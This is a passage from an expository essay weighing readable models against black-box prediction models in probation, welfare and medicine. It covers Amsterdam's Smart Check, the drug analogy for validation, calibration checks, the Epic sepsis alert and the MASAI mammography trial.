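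Tabular foundation models pose a newer challenge to Rudin's claim. These are large neural networks that developers train in advance on huge numbers of artificial data sets, so they can make predictions from a new table without the usual training. Hollmann and colleagues reported in *Nature* in 2025 that their model, TabPFN, clearly outperformed earlier methods on data sets of up to 10,000 cases. If results like this hold up in hospitals and courts, where many data sets are that small, Rudin's claim will become harder to defend. But an average lead across benchmark data sets doesn't show how much an agency would gain on its own records, so the agency would still need to test both kinds of model.

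The evidence so far suggests that, with large, well-prepared tables of records, a good readable model often predicts almost as well as the best black box. Rudin's critics and admirers sometimes make broader claims. An agency can't assume in advance that a readable model will do this well, but it also shouldn't conclude that readable models are inaccurate because an old-fashioned one performed poorly.

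### Can an officer follow forty curves?

A model that is readable in principle can still be too long for people to follow. Rudin cites the psychological finding that people can hold only seven items in mind at once, give or take two. The CORELS list is well within that limit. The Ministry of Justice's EBM has 40 curves, and possibly pair terms, so no officer could keep the whole model in mind.

An officer may not need to follow the whole model to check one person's score. An EBM can list the amounts that make up the score in order of size, and the officer can check the largest ones against the file. Rudin makes a similar point about rule-based models, which can be large and still give a short explanation for each person. If three amounts make up most of a man's score, and one depends on a conviction that isn't his, the officer can find the error quickly. But if his score consists of 40 small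 amounts, there is no short explanation, and the printout will be little more useful than a list of everything in his file.

Overlapping predictors make the curves harder to read. When two columns carry the same information, an EBM tends to split the effect between them. Setchi and colleagues count this as an advantage over regression, and it does help keep the model stable. But each curve then looks flatter than the full effect, just as each copy of *x* looked less important than the single *x*. The variables that mattered most in their models included the rate of violent and other offending, age at first sanction and whether the person had any earlier violent offence. One wrongly recorded assault could change all of these, so an officer who corrected only one of them would get the wrong answer.

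People also have to understand the predictors. The probation service's current tools use only counts of past offences that staff can work out in their heads. Setchi and colleagues got better predictions from more elaborate measures, such as offences weighted by how recent and how harmful they were. An officer can read a curve for "number of violent convictions" far more easily than one for a weighted harm index, so some of the improvement may come with a loss of readability, even though the type of model is the same.

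Setchi and colleagues interviewed 12 senior probation officers but don't report testing whether officers could use an EBM's curves to spot a mistake. Officers might struggle to do so, since seeing a model's exact weights made people worse at correcting its mistakes in the apartment-price experiments. A readable model lets an officer check a forecast, but the officer still needs time and training to do it.

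A model that experts can read isn't necessarily clear to the person it affects. *Research into fair and explainable algorithms*, an article from the Dutch national statistics office (CBS), describes Tessa Cramwinckel's research on what "explainable" means in practice. She found that in most cases scientists could explain the algorithm to each other but not to an ordinary citizen.

### Images and free text

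Short rules and additive curves depend on predictors that mean something individually. A single pixel in an X-ray doesn't, so a list of the 40 most important pixels would be useless. Rudin instead builds neural networks that classify images in a way people recognise. One identifies a bird's species by comparing parts of the photograph with parts of training photographs, such as the head or throat of a typical clay-colored sparrow, and adding up the similarities. Rudin reports that these networks are about as accurate as the black-box networks they are based on.

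This is better than a heat map, because the comparisons are part of the network's calculation. But the network also learns what counts as similar, and that part is as hard to follow as any other neural network. A doctor could see that the network had matched a shadow on an X-ray to one in an earlier patient's X-ray, but not whether the match was based on the shape, the brightness or something about the machine that took the picture.

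Text raises the same difficulty less obviously. Setchi and colleagues suggest that language models could turn probation officers' case notes into new variables, such as whether someone's drinking has recently got worse. An EBM could then show that variable's effect in a readable curve. But if the language model had misread the notes, the curve would show only that drinking had raised the person's predicted risk, and an officer would have to go back to the notes to find out why.

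### Amsterdam's readable welfare model

Amsterdam tried to make welfare checks fairer with a readable model called Smart Check, which helped staff decide which new benefit applications to investigate further. Lighthouse Reports, an investigative journalism group, found that Smart Check was an explainable boosting machine (EBM). Flagged applications weren't automatically rejected, but investigators could ask for an applicant's bank statements, summon them to a meeting or visit their home.

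The City of Amsterdam said in its entry in the Dutch algorithm register that the model showed which data had led to a flag. The city hoped that better selection would spare people unnecessary investigations, and announced a pilot from April to July 2023. Paul de Koning, the consultant who managed the pilot, was excited about its potential to remove bias, according to the Pulitzer Center.

*Inside Amsterdam's high-stakes experiment to create fair welfare AI* (Guo and Geiger, 2025) describes the city's pilot project as a failure. A copy of the investigation published by the Rainforest Journalism Fund reports that, despite spending time and money on following recommended practice, the city found the system was still neither fair nor effective.

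Amsterdam's experience doesn't count against Rudin's claim about accuracy, since a black box trained on the same records might have been just as unfair. It does show that a city can't establish that a model is fair just by reading it. The curves show how each fact changes an applicant's score, but not how often the model wrongly flags people from one group compared with another. That depends on who applies, what their files contain and whether they turn out to have done anything wrong, so the city had to run the model on real applications and compare the results.

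Comparing errors across groups requires careful choices about what to adjust for. Setchi and colleagues compared how often their models wrongly flagged people in five ethnic groups, and found no clear differences after adjusting for reoffending rates and other variables, such as age. Someone from a group that was wrongly flagged more often might reasonably object that these adjustments explain the higher rate but don't lower it.

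Readability makes some repairs easier because developers can see which curve to change, but the repairs may not work. A CBS researcher who studied fairness in a project involving the University of Amsterdam and the city's executive concluded that formulas for making an algorithm fairer don't always work as intended. The researcher also found that the amount of accuracy lost in making a model fairer depends mainly on the quality of the original data.

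## When is it justified to rely on a model that cannot be explained?

Some black boxes predict better than any readable model, and an agency that has one must decide whether good test results are enough to justify using it. People have argued about this mostly in medicine, which has a long tradition of testing things that nobody can explain.

Holm (2023), in *On the Justified Use of AI Decision Support in Evidence-Based Medicine*, describes the two main positions. On the Validation View, a clinician may use a black box if it has met medicine's safety and reliability standards for drugs and devices. On the Explanation View, the clinician also needs an explanation of why the model produced a given output. Blackman and Veerapen (2025), in *On the practical, ethical, and legal necessity of clinical Artificial Intelligence explainability*, reviewed 34 publications on the question and found no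 consensus and no trend towards one.

### The case for putting tests first

The philosopher Alex London is the best-known defender of accuracy over explanation. In passages from 2019 that Blackman and Veerapen quote, he argues that preferring a less accurate model always puts patients at risk, and that doctors already make many decisions they can't explain.

According to *Why we do need explainable AI for healthcare* (Cinà, Röber and colleagues, 2025), Ghassemi, Oakden-Rayner and Beam (2021) accept that explanations can help people study a model's general behaviour, but reject their use for single patients. Users often can't tell whether an explanation of one case is sensible, so they fall back on intuition. Holm quotes the alternative that Ghassemi and colleagues propose, which is to validate models on as many different populations as possible and show that patients do better and marginalised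 groups don't suffer disproportionately.

In *Beware explanations from AI in health care*, Babic, Gerke and colleagues (2021) argue that post-hoc explanations produce only "ersatz understanding", a false impression of knowing how the model works. They want regulators to require well-designed clinical trials instead, at least for riskier devices. They compare medical AI to a prescription drug that a doctor trusts because regulators approved it and other experts use it, even if the doctor has never read the trial.

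They object only to post-hoc explanations, not to readable models, and they accept that complex models may have no great advantage when the data are structured and the predictors meaningful. Most of the court, credit and welfare records that agencies use are of this kind, so the case for a black box is strongest for images and genetic data.

### The drug analogy

Most versions of the argument rely on a comparison with drugs:

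1. Doctors rightly use some drugs without knowing how they work.
2. What justifies using them is the evidence from tests, because plausible theories are often wrong.
3. Researchers can test a black-box model in the same way.
4. Models don't differ from drugs in any way that affects the justification.
5. So doctors may use a black-box model that passes its tests, even if nobody can explain it.

There is good evidence for the first two premises. Pierce, Van Biesen and colleagues (2022) point out in *Explainability in medicine in an era of AI-based clinical decision support systems* that citrus fruit saved sailors from scurvy long before anyone knew why. Theory has also done harm. Surgeons performed radical mastectomies for decades because they believed that removing more tissue would stop breast cancer from returning, until trials found that smaller operations worked as well.

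Cinà and colleagues call the analogy misguided. Only specialists may operate an X-ray machine, they argue, because its users have to know how it can fail, and a poor understanding of a drug is a problem to fix, so it shouldn't set the standard for models. They add that developers can both test a model and explain it. These points are reasonable, but they don't settle what to do with a model that has passed its tests and still has no reliable explanation. The third and fourth premises matter more in that case.

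### Do test results carry over?

A drug trial in one city usually gives some indication of the drug's effect in another. Pierce and colleagues quote Véliz and others, who note that aspirin always works by the same mechanism, while many algorithms change as they receive new data. A model can also fail without changing. One paper that Blackman and Veerapen review describes a model that, during development, detected diabetic eye disease better than specialists did, but couldn't grade many images from a hospital in Thailand because the lighting was poor.

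*The use of machine learning based models to predict the severity* (Lythgoe, Hamilton and colleagues, 2025) reviews 11 studies of models that predict how badly pneumonia patients will do. The studies covered 351,365 patients, but at most two tested a model on patients from a separate source, and six had a high risk of bias.

| Study | Where the researchers tested the model | AUC of the best model |
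|---|---|---|
| Feng | Same hospital | 0.98 |
| Yuan | Same hospital | 0.96 |
| Cillóniz | Separate patients | 0.83 |
| Wu | Separate patients | 0.79 |

The studies had different patients and outcomes, so the type of test may not explain the whole gap. But a hospital that bought a model because of an AUC of 0.98 could find that it performs much worse than expected. In the Cillóniz study, the Pneumonia Severity Index, an older points score, did exactly as well as the new model.

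The best reply is Blackman and Veerapen's argument that poor performance elsewhere is a fault of the algorithm and its training data, which people can discover if the developers are open about how they built it. An explanation wouldn't guarantee that a model works at a new site either. In *OASIS +*, for example, EL-Manzalawy, Abbas and colleagues (2021) built a model of 200 trees that predicts death in hospital from ten routine measurements. They used importance scores to get some insight into the model, and tested it on a random 30% of records from the hospital that supplied the training data. The scores can't show whether the model would work in another hospital. The researchers did more to answer that question by releasing the model as an online tool that others could test.

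The third premise therefore holds only in a weaker form. Researchers can test a model as they test a drug, but a passing result applies only to that version of the model, in similar settings, for a limited time.

Testing a model's accuracy also requires a clear definition of what it predicts. A review cited by Pierce and colleagues found that models predicting acute kidney injury used 44 different definitions of the condition. Most ignored urine output, although it is the strongest warning sign in the standard definition. A doctor who reads that such a model is "90% accurate" doesn't know what it predicts. Its developers can solve this by publishing their definition, without explaining the model.

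### One patient and the average

A trial measures an average effect. Suppose a model's advice saves 60 patients in every 1,000 and harms 20. The trial would show a net benefit of 40, and nobody could tell which 20 patients were harmed. The same is true of drugs, so this doesn't by itself undermine the analogy between models and drugs.

Critics quoted by Blackman and Veerapen see another difference between prescribing lithium and relying on an unexplained model. A doctor who prescribes lithium may not know how it works, but knows which facts about the patient led to the prescription, and might decide against it if the trials included few people of the patient's age or ethnicity. Blackman and Veerapen answer that a doctor can compare the patient with the model's training data in the same way.

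That works for age and ethnicity, but a drug acts on the patient's body, whereas a model uses only the patient's file. If a clerk mistypes the date of the last blood test, the model's prediction may change, but lithium's effect won't. As a remedy, Babic and colleagues suggest letting users see what the model predicts with different inputs. In their example, a doctor and parents use a decision aid together to see how various uncertainties affect the case for resuscitating a very premature baby. Trying different inputs would also have helped Glenn Rodriguez, the prisoner with a wrong answer in his COMPAS file.

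### Who is owed a reason?

Holm accepts that validation is sometimes enough, but not when a patient and clinician are supposed to decide together. He borrows an example from Bjerring and Busch in which a black box ranks removing both breasts first among the treatments for a woman with breast cancer. Her doctor can say that the model is accurate, but not why it ranks this operation above the alternatives.

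Pierce and colleagues disagree. They think accuracy is enough for today's patient if researchers keep looking for causes that would help future patients. Their view is more convincing if the model gives the likely result of each treatment instead of only ranking them. The woman could then weigh survival against side effects according to her own values, which is most of what informed consent requires.

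*In Defense of Post Hoc Explanations of Medical AI* argues that even an approximate explanation can help clinicians justify decisions they make with AI. It might, but a doctor who passes on an approximate explanation could give the patient a reason that had nothing to do with the prediction.

The analogy with unexplained drugs is weakest when the model is used for something other than treatment. A patient takes a drug for her own benefit and can refuse it, whereas a prisoner whom the parole board keeps in custody is held for other people's safety and has no choice. If he says the forecast is wrong about him, the board can't answer him by citing the model's average accuracy.

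Defenders of black-box models can reply that the board still makes the decision and can give its own reasons. Blackman and Veerapen complain that many critics treat any use of an unexplained tool as if the tool decided alone. The prisoner's lawyer can also question a board member about the decision, and *AI in Cardiac Imaging* (2020) points out that nobody can question an algorithm this way. But if the forecast changed the member's mind, an honest explanation of the decision has to include the forecast, which the member can't explain.

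Babic and colleagues make an exception for decisions such as which kidney patients get a limited number of dialysis machines. There they would prefer a readable model even if it were less accurate, and they call the lost accuracy "the price we pay for procedural fairness". Bail, parole and welfare decisions raise the same concern.

### What each safeguard can find

If tests are to replace explanations, an agency needs several kinds, because each misses something.

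| Safeguard | Problems it can reveal | Problems it can miss |
|---|---|---|
| Validation at new sites | Accuracy that depends on one site's patients or record-keeping | Failures at untested sites, or later on |
| Calibration | Predicted risks that are too high or too low | Errors that cancel out among people with the same predicted risk |
| Error rates by subgroup | More false alarms or missed cases in one group | Problems in small or unrecorded groups, and bias in the recorded outcome |
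| Randomised trial of the decision | Whether people do better when staff have the forecast | Which individuals it harms, and effects elsewhere |
| Monitoring for drift | Changes in the inputs or in accuracy | Errors whose results come late or never |
| Referral of unfamiliar cases | Files unlike the training data | People who are unusual in ways the file doesn't record |

Calibration is the agreement between predicted risks and what happens. To check it, an analyst groups people with similar predictions and compares the expected number of outcomes with the actual number. In this invented example, a model sorts 1,000 patients at each of two hospitals by their risk of death:

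| Predicted risk | Patients | Expected deaths | Deaths at the original hospital | Deaths at the new hospital |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5% | 600 | 30 | 31 | 15 |
| 20% | 300 | 60 | 58 | 33 |
| 50% | 100 | 50 | 51 | 33 |
| Total | 1,000 | 140 | 140 | 81 |

The model ranks patients about equally well at both hospitals (AUC 0.76 at the first and 0.77 at the second), but its predictions are much too high at the second. If doctors there moved everyone with a predicted risk above 15% to intensive care, they would move the 300 patients in the middle group, whose real risk is 11%. An analyst can correct this by lowering the predictions, without knowing how the model works. But even a well-calibrated model can mislead doctors, as the asthma case showed.

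Subgroup checks need a lot of data. If 30 patients from a minority group died and the model had flagged 24 of them, its true detection rate for that group could plausibly be between about 63% and 90%. A police force also can't tell from arrest records whether its officers arrest one group more readily than another for the same behaviour.

A trial of the decision randomly assigns patients, doctors or wards to two groups, one with the forecast and one without, then compares what happens to the patients. Blackman and Veerapen quote critics who say that an accurate model doesn't necessarily improve anyone's health, because the result also depends on how staff respond to it. This is a good reason to run trials rather than rely on accuracy figures.

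Monitoring becomes harder when people act on the predictions. If an alert leads doctors to treat a patient who then recovers, the alert looks like a false alarm in the records. Developers who retrain the model on those records may teach it that such patients are safe. In parole and lending, mistaken denials never appear in the records, because nobody learns what the people who were turned down would have done.

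To decide which cases to refer to a specialist, an analyst can measure how far a new case is from the most similar training cases. Lu, Swisher and colleagues (2023), in *On the importance of interpretable machine learning predictions*, calculate this for a breast lump described by nine measurements. Its seven nearest neighbours in the training data were at an average distance of 4.5, compared with 10.2 for the training cases as a whole. A hospital could set a limit and refer any case beyond it. A similar limit wouldn't have caught the man with a long record in Leeds who looked like a first offender in Durham, because his file resembled thousands of others.

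### A sepsis alert and a breast-screening trial

Testing showed that hundreds of American hospitals were already using a weak model. Epic, a supplier of hospital records software, sold an alert for sepsis, a life-threatening reaction to infection. It kept the formula secret and reported an AUC between 0.76 and 0.83. In 2021 Wong and colleagues published a test on 38,455 hospital stays in Michigan, 2,552 of which involved sepsis, and measured an AUC of 0.63. At the threshold they examined, the model raised an alert in 6,971 stays, of which only 843 involved sepsis. About seven in eight alerts were therefore false, and the model missed two-thirds of the sepsis cases.

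Wong and colleagues found this out without needing the formula. The model was a form of logistic regression, so Epic could have published every weight. Doctors might well have found the weights sensible, but they still wouldn't have known how many patients the model missed.

An AI system that reads mammograms did much better in a Swedish trial called MASAI. The trial randomly assigned about 106,000 women either to the usual reading by two radiologists or to a procedure in which the system scored each scan. One radiologist read most of the scored scans, and two read those with the highest scores. The system also marked suspicious areas but didn't explain its scores. Hernström and colleagues reported in 2025 that the new procedure found 6.4 cancers per 1,000 women, compared with 5.0 with the usual one, and needed 44% fewer readings. The false alarm rates were similar, at 1.5% and 1.4%.

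Finding more cancers isn't always a benefit, since some would never have caused harm, so the trial's later results on cancers found between screenings, published in 2026, are important. These cancers were no more common with the system (1.55 per 1,000 women, compared with 1.76), and the small difference in its favour could be due to chance. This is strong evidence for using this system in this way in similar programmes. It doesn't show that other systems are safe, or that a hospital could do without the radiologist.

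### What importance scores are still good for

Importance scores can help developers decide whether a model is worth testing. Cinà and colleagues suggest using explanations to discard clinically implausible models before an expensive trial, and to choose which patient characteristics to balance between the trial's groups.

The scores are particularly useful for finding leaked data, meaning information that wouldn't be available when staff need the prediction. Suppose a referral to end-of-life care ranks first in a model that predicts death. Doctors often make that referral after concluding that the patient is dying, so the prediction would just repeat their conclusion. Lythgoe and colleagues criticise some of the pneumonia studies for the related fault of using predictors that were part of the outcome's definition. Feng's neural network would be worth checking for leaks because its AUC was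 0.98, while six other algorithms with the same 62 predictors scored between 0.78 and 0.84. A gap that large needs an explanation, though it doesn't prove that anything leaked.

Attributions can reveal suspicious shortcuts too. CHAI's *Causality in Explainable AI* describes a model that correctly classified a brain scan as showing a tumour, but the explanation highlighted the patient's eyeball. Researchers now commonly remove eyes and skulls from brain scans before training. In tabular data, a similar shortcut might be a patient-number prefix that identifies the cancer ward.

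Importance scores can also help an agency choose what data to collect. The right measure for this is how much accuracy a model loses when it is refitted without a predictor. EL-Manzalawy and colleagues' comparison of older intensive care scores shows that the loss from using fewer measurements can be small. One score with ten measurements and no laboratory tests had an AUC of 0.77, while others with 14 and 20 measurements had AUCs of 0.80 and 0.78.

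In all these uses, somebody treats the score as a reason to investigate and then checks the data.

### What developers have to disclose

The main reporting standard for medical prediction models is TRIPOD+AI, a 27-item checklist from 2024 that replaced a 2015 version. Under this standard, researchers should describe their data, how they handled missing values, what they did about fairness, and how well the model performed, including in important subgroups. They should also provide the formula, code or some other access that lets outsiders run the model on new patients. They do not have to explain individual predictions. A study can report everything correctly and still describe a poor model.

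PROBAST+AI, published in 2025, helps reviewers judge the quality of research on predictive models. It has 16 questions about how researchers developed a model and 18 about how they evaluated it. Lythgoe and colleagues used its predecessor to rate the pneumonia studies.

American law gives developers a reason to explain their models but doesn't require them to. Software that supports clinical decisions can avoid regulation as a medical device if, among other conditions, health professionals can independently review the basis for its recommendations. The developer of a black box generally has to meet the Food and Drug Administration's (FDA) requirements for medical devices. The condition about independent review comes from a 2016 statute, and the FDA revised its guidance on it in January 2026.

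The drug analogy calls for official testing in place of an explanation. But Babic and colleagues reported in 2021 that the FDA had cleared most AI devices because they were substantially equivalent to something already on sale, usually without a clinical trial. A doctor who trusts such a device as if it were an approved drug may be assuming more evidence than there is.

Starting in January 2025, another American rule required suppliers of certified health records software to give users 31 kinds of information about their predictive tools, including the results of validity and fairness tests. In December 2025, the health department proposed dropping this requirement. The EU's AI Act will require suppliers of high-risk medical AI to state its accuracy and, where appropriate, its performance for particular groups, but the rules for AI in regulated products have been postponed until August 2028.

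### Which uses are justified?

A black box is easiest to justify when no readable model is nearly as accurate, its mistakes are soon discovered, and the people affected can refuse it. It is hardest to justify when the state uses it to impose a burden and never finds out what would have happened without that burden. The verdicts below are judgments about typical cases, and a good local comparison with a readable model could change some of them.

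| Use | Harm from one error | Is a readable model about as accurate? | Can staff observe the errors? | Duty to give reasons | Is a black box justified? |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Choosing which records to check for typing errors | Low | Possibly | Yes, at once | None | Yes, after an ordinary accuracy test |
| Reading mammograms with a radiologist | High | Unlikely | Yes, within a few years | Moderate | Yes, after a trial like MASAI |
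| Warning of sepsis on a ward | High | Often | Mostly, within days | Moderate | Only if it clearly beats a readable model at that hospital |
| Offering voluntary services to people on probation | Low | Often | Partly, because the services may prevent offences | Moderate | Yes, for a trial period alongside a readable model |
| Refusing credit | Moderate | Often | Only for approved applicants | Strong | Only if it is clearly more accurate and the lender can give true reasons |
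| Rationing dialysis | High | Possibly | Only in part | Strong | No, even at some cost in accuracy |
| Refusing bail or parole | High | Often | Only for people released | Strong | No |
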